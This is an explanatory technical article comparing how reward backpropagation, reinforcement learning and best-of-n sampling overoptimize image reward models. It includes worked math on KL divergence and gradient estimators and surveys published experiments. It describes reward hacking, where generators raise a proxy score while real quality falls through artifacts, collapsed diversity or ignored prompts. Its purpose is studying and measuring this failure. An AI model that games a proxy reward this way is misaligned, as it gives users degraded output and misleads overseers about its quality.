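# How fast reward backpropagation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling overoptimize the same reward model

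## Proxy rewards, held-out rewards and three ways to optimize

A reward model is a neural network that scores a generative model's output, as a cheaper substitute for human ratings. Developers tune the generator to raise the score. Up to a point this improves the output, but past that point the score keeps rising while the output gets no better, or gets worse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from text prompts, on 40 animal prompts to raise its score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates the look of a picture from 1 to 10. With a method called DRaFT, the average rating rose from 5.40 to 7.22, while the average from ImageReward, a second scorer not used in the tuning, fell from 0.90 to 0.19. The 0.19 is rough, since it averages three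 runs with a standard deviation of 0.64. But it comes from the last checkpoint before what Lee and colleagues judged to be over-optimization, so the ImageReward score was already falling by then. A reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison also raised the aesthetic score while lowering the ImageReward score.

The two scorers measure different things, which explains part of the gap. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aesthetic predictor as a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings (numerical summaries of an image, from a network that learned to match images with captions), fitted to 176,000 human ratings. It never receives the prompt. ImageReward does, as *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) points out, so its score can drop when an attractive picture no longer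 shows the animal in the prompt. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, warn of this problem above a certain aesthetic score, and they stopped training at the seventh epoch to prevent it.

A scorer can leave out something people care about. It can also measure roughly the right thing but score unfamiliar outputs incorrectly because of how it learned.

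### How a reward model learns, and where it errs

The aesthetic predictor learned from ratings on a scale, but most reward models learn from choices. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two outputs and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a pretrained network with one extra output, a single number $r(x,y)$ for the output $y$. Training treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of the labeller's choice:

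$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means that the first output should win 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over the winners. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted every reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* so that the starting generator scored 0 on average.

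When labellers compare the same two outputs many times, the fitted gap between their scores is stable. If one output wins 700 comparisons out of 1,000, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 points. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises, because the winner has no recorded defeats to limit its score. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives an example with three options, in which labellers compare options one and two a thousand times, and options one and three once. If option three wins its single comparison by luck, its fitted score ends up far too high, and an optimizer that relies on the scores chooses option three even though its true reward is zero.

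Neural networks share what they learn between similar outputs, so no real output is quite as isolated as option three. But the comparisons do cluster, since they typically come from the starting model, while the reward model must score a generator that moves further away with each update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this mismatch as the source of overoptimization. Good average accuracy on the original comparisons gives little protection, because optimization favors high scores, and some outputs score high because the reward model's error is large and positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point in statistical terms. A standard example for language models is length. If longer answers won more often in the comparisons, the reward model may have learned to use length to predict preference,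 which is harmless until somebody optimizes the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a correlation that has become a target.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) directly measured one such blind spot in image scorers. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible artifacts and one that had none. HPS, a scorer trained on human preferences, gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs. The aesthetic predictor did so in 84, fewer than the 101 expected by chance. On average, a generator therefore loses no reward from scorers like these when it learns to produce mangled limbs.

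### Proxy, held-out and gold rewards

The *proxy reward* is the score being optimized. A *held-out reward* is a score from a judge that the optimizer never sees, used to estimate true quality. ImageReward was the held-out reward in the opening case. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this a routine test by tuning on one reward, plotting the score from another against it, and checking whether the curve bends down.

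It is only an estimate, though. On the artifact pairs of Hong and colleagues, ImageReward scored the clean image higher 133 times out of 202, with 7 ties, which is better than the others just mentioned but still not very good. Scorers can also make the same mistakes. HPSv2 and PickScore, two popular preference scorers for images, are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. If one is the proxy and the other is the judge, a flaw they share will look like a real improvement.

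Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this model scored higher as better, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The large model's score is then a *gold reward*, a held-out reward that also supplied the labels for the proxy and counts as the truth within the experiment. Checking any output costs almost nothing. But such an experiment measures how one network departs from another, and applying its results to human judgement relies on an analogy.

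*Overoptimization* is when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls. The *turning point* is the amount of optimization at which the held-out reward peaks. A run in which the proxy exaggerates a real improvement has not yet reached the turning point. Many papers on image generators use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing as overoptimization. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that harms the true objective.

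One more quantity comes up constantly, the distance between the tuned model and the one it started from. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model produces output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after optimization:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a model can give only a short answer or a long one, each with probability 0.5, and optimization raises the probability of the long answer to 0.9. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. If the long answer became certain, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. If the long answer had started with a probability of only 1%, making it certain would give a divergence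 of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. Making a rare output common therefore increases the divergence more than shifting probability between outputs that the model already produces often does. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats.

### From noise to an image, and why text is different

Most of the evidence on optimizers that use the reward model's derivatives comes from diffusion and flow models, which build an image gradually. Sampling starts from an array of random Gaussian noise. A network takes the noisy array, the prompt and the current noise level and estimates the noise. The sampler removes a portion of it and passes the result back to the network. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps. In a flow model the network instead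 predicts a velocity $v_i$, the direction in which the array should move. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step as $x_{i-1} = x_i - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\,v_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the noise level at step $i$. In Stable Diffusion the array is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the final array into pixels. Each operation in this chain is differentiable, so a tiny change in the network's weights causes a tiny change in the pixels and therefore in the score. The chain rule gives the exact rate at which the score changes with the weights.

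A language model breaks the chain of derivatives at every token (a word or a piece of one), because it computes a probability for each possible token and then draws one at random. If the random numbers behind the draw are held fixed, a tiny change in the weights almost always leaves the token unchanged and occasionally swaps it for another. The derivative of the text with respect to the weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the reward model's gradient can't reach the weights. Some approximations replace the discrete choice with a smooth one. Lee and colleagues compared their method with DRAKES, which backpropagates rewards through a discrete diffusion model that generates DNA sequences. But the standard methods for ordinary language models use only the sampled text and its score.

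### The three families of optimizer

*Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ outputs for the same prompt from the unchanged starting model, scores each one and keeps the output with the highest proxy reward. Raising $n$ applies more optimization. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged. Every prompt requires generating $n$ outputs to get one.

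*Policy-gradient reinforcement learning* changes the weights of the generator, which is called the policy. Training repeatedly samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The two methods most common for text compute the expected score differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average score. If four responses score 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 6.2, the average is 5.6, so the last response is 0.6 above it and the first is 0.4 below. GRPO then rescales these differences to set the size of the update. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that, in the version for flow models, the reward therefore affects training only through how it ranks and spaces the samples for the same prompt.

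PPO and GRPO both reuse a batch of samples for several updates, and the samples go stale as the policy changes. PPO therefore divides the probability of each sampled action under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and clips this ratio when it gets too far from 1, which removes the incentive to move further on that batch. GRPO uses the same clipping. Developers often also penalize KL divergence from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in most of their runs.

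Black and colleagues adapted the same loop to images and called it denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is intractable, but the probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute because each step draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. DDPO treats every step as one action in a sequence, gives the reward only when the image is finished, and then raises or lowers the probability of all the steps that led there. The reward model could be any program that returns a number.

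*Direct reward backpropagation* also generates an image from a prompt and some noise, but it computes the derivative of the reward model's score with respect to each pixel as well as the score itself. The derivative gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, which then move in the direction that raises the score. A policy-gradient method has to infer that direction from the scores of many samples.

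Methods in this family differ mainly in how far back the gradient travels. In the basic form of DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), introduced by Clark and colleagues, it travels through the full sampling chain. This takes a lot of memory, and as Wang and colleagues explain, the derivatives of successive steps multiply together, so the gradient can explode on its way to the early steps. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step, but adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times and combines the gradients from these copies, which reduces the variance of the estimate. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, also limits the backward path to a few steps. ReFL (reward feedback learning), introduced alongside ImageReward, stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the clean image in one jump, and scores the prediction. Related methods leave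 the weights unchanged and send the gradient to the initial noise of a single image.

The practical difference between the methods is that backpropagation needs the reward model's derivatives, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning need only its values. The latter two therefore work just as well when the reward is the size of a JPEG file, or when a vision-language model describes the picture and a second program compares the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues tried both rewards. Backpropagation needs a reward that is differentiable or can be approximated by a differentiable function. Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards meet this condition in practice, and that reinforcement learning then discards useful information.

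### What "faster" could mean

Hong and colleagues attribute to earlier work the hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. This is plausible because the gradient shows which small changes raise the score, whether or not they improve the picture. A method that follows it could therefore find the reward model's errors before a method that uses only scores. The central question is whether pathwise optimizers, which use this gradient, reach the turning point sooner on the same reward model, and by how much.

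Saying that one method overoptimizes sooner than another requires a common measure of optimization. Training steps are a poor measure because a step is a different amount of work in each method, and best-of-n has no training steps. Lee and colleagues, for example, ran DDPO for 500 epochs and every other method for 100. Counting calls to the reward model allows a comparison with best-of-n, but it leaves out the backward pass through the reward model, which only reward backpropagation requires. Total compute includes that pass but also depends on hardware and on how well each team wrote its code. KL divergence describes the tuned model regardless of how it was trained, which seems more principled, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods because it grows at very different rates in each.

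The last option is to compare the optimizers by proxy reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that held-out reward peaks after 100 updates with a pathwise optimizer and after 5,000 with a reinforcement-learning method, and that the proxy reward is 6.8 at both peaks. Counted in updates, the pathwise optimizer overoptimizes fifty times faster, but both methods begin to overoptimize at the same proxy reward. A developer who stops at 6.8 gets the full benefit either way, and gets it much sooner with the pathwise method. If the pathwise run instead peaked at a proxy reward of 6.5 and the other at 7.0, and held-out reward was also lower at the pathwise peak, then using the gradient would have done some harm that stopping early could not repair.

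## Locating the point where proxy gains stop tracking quality

In the invented runs above, overoptimization starts when held-out reward peaks. Papers also use the term for at least three other events: held-out reward still rises, but by less per point of proxy reward than before; held-out reward falls below the starting model's score; or the generator produces nearly the same picture every time while average scores look fine. These events happen at different moments in the same run, so how much faster one optimizer overoptimizes than another can depend on which event is used.

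### One curve, four answers

Let $p$ be the gain in proxy reward since the start of training and $h$ the gain in true quality. Suppose that two optimizers both follow the curve

$$h = p - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

At first, a small gain in proxy reward brings an equal gain in quality, but at $p=1$ it brings half as much. Average quality $h$ peaks at 1 when $p=2$ and returns to its starting level at $p=4$. The pathwise optimizer gains one point of proxy reward every 50 updates. The reinforcement-learning method slows down, needing $1000p^2$ updates to gain $p$ points. Suppose also that the variety of the images falls by half after 80 updates in the pathwise run and after 5,760 in the reinforcement-learning run. At both moments $h$ is 0.96, close to its peak.

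| Event | Proxy gain | Pathwise updates | Reinforcement-learning updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on proxy reward halves | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Quality peaks | 2 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Quality falls to its starting level | 4 | 200 | 16,000 | 80 |
| Diversity halves | 1.6 and 2.4 | 80 | 5,760 | 72 |

Two papers could analyze the same two runs and correctly report that the pathwise optimizer overoptimizes 20 times sooner in one paper and 80 times sooner in the other. The methods reach each event at the same proxy reward, except for the loss of diversity, which the pathwise optimizer reaches at a lower proxy reward.

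A falling return is the weakest evidence of a problem. Gao and colleagues discuss a simple model in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an output's proxy reward is one point higher, its true reward is higher on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the true reward and the proxy's noise have equal variances, each point of proxy gain brings half a point of true reward on average, and the other half is noise. That fraction stays the same however far the optimizer goes, so true reward never peaks, and stopping early only loses quality. A gap between proxy and held-out reward, even a widening one, is compatible with this fairly harmless case. But the gold reward in the experiment rose and then fell, so noise of this kind can't have been the whole explanation.

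*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy until the true reward falls below that of a base policy, so its threshold is the starting level. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is a short commute. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving, and a controller trained on speed counts as hacking if it does worse on the true reward than human drivers. We can apply this definition without finding the peak, but it is lenient. After 190 pathwise updates on the curve above, $h$ is 0.19, so the run has lost four fifths of its best gain and still doesn't count as reward hacking.

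Diversity has to be measured separately because a reward model scores one image at a time. A generator that returns the same high-scoring image for every request still gets a high average score. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) studies this collapse in diversity during reinforcement fine-tuning, so it compares methods on both reward and diversity.

The peak, or turning point, is what matters to a developer who wants the best average quality, but one who also needs variety may have to stop before it.

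### Judges, and the flaws they share

All of this assumed that true quality is observable. Human raters come closest to observing it, but a peak is hard to locate from their votes because the curve is flat there. Suppose that $h$ uses the same log-odds scale as a reward model. Between updates 80 and 100 of the pathwise run, quality rises by 0.04. Raters comparing images from the two checkpoints would prefer the later ones 51% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes. The votes also need cleaning. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, after its developers filtered out careless voters and low-quality prompts.

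People notice flaws that a reward model misses. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL quickly raised the ImageReward score while the pictures became over-detailed and filled with high-frequency noise. Its evidence is a set of example images, which show the degradation but not when it began.

A gold model can score every checkpoint with little compute, but most comparisons of image generators use a second preference model instead, and the choice of that model matters a great deal. HPSv2 and PickScore both use OpenCLIP-H, a version of CLIP, as Clark and colleagues note, but they were trained on different data. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) gives HPSv2's training set as 798,000 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, HPSv2's developers used ChatGPT to clean many of the prompts. PickScore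 was trained on data from users of a web app who wrote whatever prompts they liked, and tuning on it may make a generator produce more not-safe-for-work images, even for innocent prompts. HPSv2 might detect that flaw because its training data was different. But if OpenCLIP-H doesn't encode some detail of an image, both scorers are likely to miss it.

A shared flaw can move the apparent turning point a long way. Suppose that the judge on the invented curve also rewards the flaw that the optimizer is exploiting, and that this adds half a point to its score for each point of proxy reward. The judge's score is then

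$$h + \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3p}{2} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

which peaks at $p=3$, where true quality has already fallen from 1 to 0.75. The pathwise run seems to peak at 150 updates and the other at 9,000. The delay is bad enough, but the ratio between the methods has also changed, from 40 to 60. If the shared flaw added a full point per point, the judge's score would peak at $p=4$, just as the last of the real improvement disappeared.

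It is hard to tell how often this happens with real scorers. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used different reward models to choose training examples for inpainting (filling in a missing part of an image). With one of two base models, the public reward models mostly rated the system trained on HPSv2's choices above its competitors, while GPT-4 clearly preferred the one trained on PickScore's. The paper suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers share biases. That is a reasonable guess, but the error could also be GPT-4's.

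Scores can also rise together for good reasons. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), training on a preference scorer called MPS also raised the score from VILA, an aesthetic scorer, because attractiveness is part of what people prefer in images. A rise in the held-out score is therefore ambiguous, and a fall is more informative if that score measures something the developer cares about.

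One precaution is to choose a judge that differs from the proxy. Zhang and colleagues tuned runs on three scorers built on CLIP and judged them with ImageReward, which is built on a different network, BLIP. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* pairs ImageReward with the aesthetic predictor because improving one need not improve the other. This helps, but the artifact test by Hong and colleagues suggests that a judge with a different architecture can still miss flaws. Two dedicated image-quality scorers, MANIQA and DeQA, scored the clean image higher in only 80 and 104 of the 202 pairs, respectively. UnifiedReward, which uses a multimodal language model, ranked 86 pairs correctly and 24 incorrectly, and rated the other 92 as ties.

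In the same paper's training runs, the turning point depends on how quality is measured. As the image generator Janus-Pro was tuned to raise its HPS score, its aesthetic score rose too, but measures of whether the picture contained the right objects in the right arrangement fell. Judging by the aesthetic score would therefore have placed the turning point later than judging by the object detector.

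Distribution measures compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of features from an image classifier, and lower is better. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to the generated set, and coverage is the share that have a generated image in their immediate neighbourhood. Both can fall when a generator loses variety, so *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) treats them as primary measures alongside FID. In its experiment, fast image generators learned to imitate a slow one. One fast generator had better coverage than the slow one (0.82 against 0.78) but worse FID (18.84 against 13.74), so these measures can also conflict. They also depend on the reference images. If a developer wants images that look less like ordinary photographs, FID measured against ordinary photographs will get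 worse as the generator gets closer to that goal.

### A worked case: the aesthetic score as proxy

Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *PRDP*, provide a small table with one proxy and two held-out judges. Their method, proximal reward difference prediction, needs only reward values, like DDPO. It draws two images $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt and trains the generator towards

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)} = \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

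where $a$ and $b$ stand for the whole sequence of denoising steps that led to each image. The left side is how much more the tuned model favours $a$ over $b$ than the starting model did. Making $\beta$ ten times larger makes the target shift ten times smaller, so $\beta$ acts as the strength of a KL penalty.

They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal prompts to raise the aesthetic score, for 250 epochs with 512 reward queries in each. The DDPO run had no KL penalty. The scores in the supplement to *PRDP* are averages over 64 images for each training prompt:

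| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | HPSv2 (held out) | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by 4.03 points on a ten-point scale, but both held-out scores fell below the untuned model's. Deng and colleagues report that its images did not follow the prompt and looked similar for all the animals, so diversity had collapsed as well. DDPO never uses the reward model's gradient, so an optimizer can overoptimize badly without it.

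At β = 1, the two held-out scorers disagree on whether the tuned model is better than the untuned one: PickScore is higher and HPSv2 is lower. Whether this run counts as reward hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition therefore depends on which scorer one trusts, though both have the same underlying network. Going from β = 10 to β = 1 raises the aesthetic score from 7.45 to 8.62 and lowers both PickScore and HPSv2.

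The PRDP runs may not lie on a single curve, because each used a different penalty and the table gives only each run's endpoint. If they do, the turning point is between aesthetic scores of 5.49 and 8.62 for both judges, since each judge's score is highest at the middle of the three points. That interval covers most of the aesthetic score's useful range, and for HPSv2 the middle score exceeds the starting score by only 0.0005, with no error bar.

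### What a matched comparison holds fixed

Comparing this table with the DRaFT run of Lee and colleagues provides very little evidence about the effect of gradients. The DRaFT run reached an aesthetic score of 7.22 while its ImageReward score fell, whereas PRDP reached 7.45 at β = 10 and the scores from both of its judges rose slightly. But the two runs used different starting models, prompts and judges, and the PRDP run had a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

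A fair test would use the same reward model for both optimizers and apply it to the same kind of input. Wang and colleagues explain that ReFL and DRaFT-LV score an estimate of the finished image, while other methods score the finished image itself. Starting weights and image size also matter. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that the same rewards stayed useful for longer on images 64 pixels wide than on those 512 pixels wide.

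Whether an optimizer works at all can depend on the prompt set. Deng and colleagues ran DDPO with HPSv2 as the reward and found it stable on the 45 animal prompts, but it failed on a set of about 100,000. DDPO normally compares each image's reward with earlier rewards for the same prompt, and in the larger run each prompt appeared only about five times. Removing that comparison made DDPO unstable on the 45 prompts as well. A pathwise method doesn't need to estimate a prompt's usual reward, so switching from the small set to the large one would have favoured it for reasons unrelated to overoptimization.

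The number of trainable parameters is another condition to match. Many experiments freeze the original network and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, which limits how much training can change the generator. In *ReDiF*, changing PPO's clipping range had little effect on the results with an adapter but a strong effect when the full network was trained.

The sampler is harder to equalize. PPO needs random noise in each denoising step, because otherwise it has no probabilities to raise or lower, while reward backpropagation usually runs through a deterministic chain. Tighkhorshid and colleagues gave their two optimizers the same reward, starting weights and budget, but acknowledge that the backpropagation runs also used a deterministic chain and a shortened backward pass. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the optimizer, the sampler and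 the shortened backward pass.

In the PRDP table, changing the regularization strength β from 0.1 to 10 within one method moved the held-out scores far more than switching from DDPO to PRDP at β = 0.1. So if only one of the optimizers being compared has a KL penalty, the penalty may well determine the result.

Tuning effort is the easiest condition to neglect. A higher learning rate usually makes the turning point come after fewer updates, so the ratio between two methods' update counts at that point partly reflects the learning rates chosen for them. The settings in each method's original paper may suit a different model or reward, so it would be fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs and compare their best held-out results. A judge whose scores are used to choose the settings is no longer fully held out, so the final comparison needs fresh prompts and preferably another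 judge.

### Checkpoints

Even a well-matched experiment can miss the peak if its checkpoints are too far apart. On the invented curve, suppose that both runs save a checkpoint every 150 updates. The pathwise run peaks at update 100, but its best saved checkpoint is at 150, where $h$ is 0.75. The next one, at 300, is far below the starting level. The reinforcement-learning run has a checkpoint at update 4,050, almost exactly at its peak, with $h$ very close to 1. The measured ratio of updates needed to reach the peak is therefore 27 instead of 40. Reinforcement learning also appears to reach higher quality, although the two peaks are equal by construction. With checkpoints every 250 updates, the best pathwise checkpoint would be the untrained model.

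Without measurement noise, the highest score recorded at any checkpoint can't exceed the curve's true maximum, and it falls further short when the curve changes a lot between checkpoints. Spacing checkpoints by an equal number of updates therefore understates the faster optimizer's peak relative to the slower one's. Noise widens this gap because the slower run has more checkpoints near its peak, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

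The same rounding affects simpler measures of speed. *RiDEx* (2026) defines the time to a target as the GPU time at the first evaluated checkpoint that reaches it. One of its variants took 7.64 hours to reach a target HPSv2 score and a competing method took 114.63, a 15-fold speedup. If checkpoints were two hours apart, the faster run might have crossed the target soon after 5.64 hours, and the speedup could be as high as 20-fold. The same two-hour error would change the slower run's time by less than 2%.

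Comparing only final checkpoints is even worse, because a single score can't show which side of the peak a run is on. The pathwise run on the invented curve has $h=0.96$ both at update 80, before the peak, and at update 120, after it. Wang and colleagues tuned three image generators on HPSv2.1 with seven pathwise methods, and all four held-out scores ended above their starting values in every case. As far as those judges can detect, no run ended below its starting quality, but each could have stopped before its peak or past it.

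Quality can fall between two checkpoints and later recover. In *ReDiF*, two of the older methods for speeding up a generator made FID worse than at the start for 80 to 100 epochs before improving it. Those methods weren't optimizing a reward model, but the example is a good reason to continue a run for some time after the first decline.

A better schedule is to save a checkpoint each time the proxy reward rises by a fixed amount, say 0.2 points. Both runs on the invented curve would then have ten checkpoints on the way to the peak, at the same proxy rewards. Scoring the best few again on new images would remove most of the advantage that any of them gained by chance.

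## How pathwise and score-function gradients differ

On the invented curve, the pathwise optimizer peaked after 100 updates and reinforcement learning after 4,000. Such a gap can arise even when both methods optimize the same expected reward, because the pathwise optimizer estimates the gradient from the reward model's derivatives, while reinforcement learning estimates it from the scores of random samples.

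### Two estimates of one gradient

Each step of a noisy diffusion sampler draws from a Gaussian distribution, so a single Gaussian draw is enough to derive both methods. Suppose that a generator with weights $\theta$ computes a mean $\mu(\theta)$ and adds noise:

$$x = \mu(\theta) + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x)]$.

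The pathwise estimate holds the noise $\varepsilon$ fixed, so that $x$ is an ordinary function of $\theta$, and applies the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla r(x)\right]$$

The score-function gradient instead treats the outputs as fixed and asks how their probabilities change with $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, the derivative of $\int r(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx$ is the average of $r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)$. For a Gaussian, $\ln p_\theta(x)$ is $-|x-\mu|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which gives

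$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} r(x)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right]$$

The two formulas differ in one factor. The pathwise one has $\nabla r(x)$ where the score-function one has $r(x)\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. These factors have the same average, by integration by parts. The standard normal density satisfies $\varphi'(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\,\varphi(\varepsilon)$, so in each coordinate

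$$\int r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \sigma \int r'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ turns one factor into the other. The step needs a reward without jumps whose derivative has a finite average.

For a chain of many steps, the same argument applies to each step, with $r$ replaced by the expected final reward from that point onwards. Summing over the steps gives the full gradient. Tighkhorshid and colleagues therefore say that reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation estimate the same gradient in expectation on the same stochastic chain. They cite the standard reference, Mohamed and colleagues' 2020 survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*.

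### A worked example

Let the output be $x = \theta + \varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, and let the reward be $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. The expected reward is $w \cdot \theta$, so the true gradient is $w$. The pathwise estimate is also $w$ for every sample, so it has no variance.

The score-function estimate is $(r(x) - b)\,\varepsilon$. The baseline $b$ can be any constant, because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, and the usual choice is the mean reward. The estimate from one sample is then $(w \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. Its average is $w$, and its expected squared length is

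$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\,|\varepsilon|^2\right] = 3 + (d-1) = d+2$$

The 3 is the fourth moment of the noise along $w$, and each of the other $d-1$ directions adds 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a total variance of $d+1$. Without the baseline, the variance would increase by $d$ times the squared mean reward, so a mean reward of 10 would make the variance roughly a hundred times larger.

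With $d = 1{,}000$ and a batch of 100, the variance of the averaged estimate is $1{,}001/100$, or about 10. The typical error is therefore about 3.2, while the gradient itself has length 1. The estimate has a cosine of about 0.30 with $w$, and 91% of its squared length lies in directions that don't affect the reward. Steps in those directions still move the generator away from where it started, so estimator noise increases the KL divergence. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 4,300 samples.

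The reason is that a single number, the sample's reward, scales the update in all 1,000 noise coordinates. If a sample scores well because of its noise along $w$, the update also reinforces its noise in the other 999 directions. Averaging over more samples reduces this effect, but slowly.

The pathwise estimate was exact because the reward was linear, so its slope was the same everywhere. For other rewards, it can be noisier than the score-function estimate. One example is the one-dimensional reward $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The sine term changes the reward by at most 0.01, but the derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Both estimates still average almost exactly 1, but the variance is about 50 for the pathwise estimate and 2 for the score-function estimate. A reward model can therefore be within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere and still have badly wrong slopes.

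### What breaks the equivalence

Almost no real pair of training runs meets the conditions of the proof.

DRaFT-K and DRaFT-LV truncate backpropagation by treating the image from an earlier step as a constant, although it also depends on the weights. This can bias the gradient's direction as well as its length. Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ outputs $x_1 = \theta$ at the first step and $x_2 = \theta - 2x_1$ at the second. The final output is $-\theta$, so its derivative is −1, but a backward pass that treats $x_1$ as a constant gives +1.

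Truncation evidently does less harm with real denoisers than this suggests, because Clark and colleagues got better results from the truncated gradient. On the aesthetic reward, performance declined as $K$ rose above 10. The gradient grew explosively with $K$, and clipping it recovered only part of the lost performance. Tighkhorshid and colleagues object that truncation gives the earliest steps no credit for the final image. The truncated gradient does leave those steps out, but all the steps share the same weights, so training changes the early steps too. When Clark and colleagues switched the tuned adapter on for only part of the sampling chain, they found that it mattered early in sampling as well as at the end, even though they had trained it through the last step alone. DRaFT-LV, which uses two extra noised copies of each image, learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10%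 more compute, but it has the same truncation bias.

**Deterministic samplers.** The score-function formula divides by $\sigma$, so it is undefined for a step without noise. Tighkhorshid and colleagues add noise at every step in training, then evaluate the generator with a deterministic sampler. They don't claim that this mismatch is harmless. On the rippled reward, noise with $\sigma = 1$ also averages the ripples away, while a pathwise optimizer without noise would follow the slope at a single point. The difference is smaller in an image generator, because the random starting noise does some of this averaging even if the later steps are deterministic.

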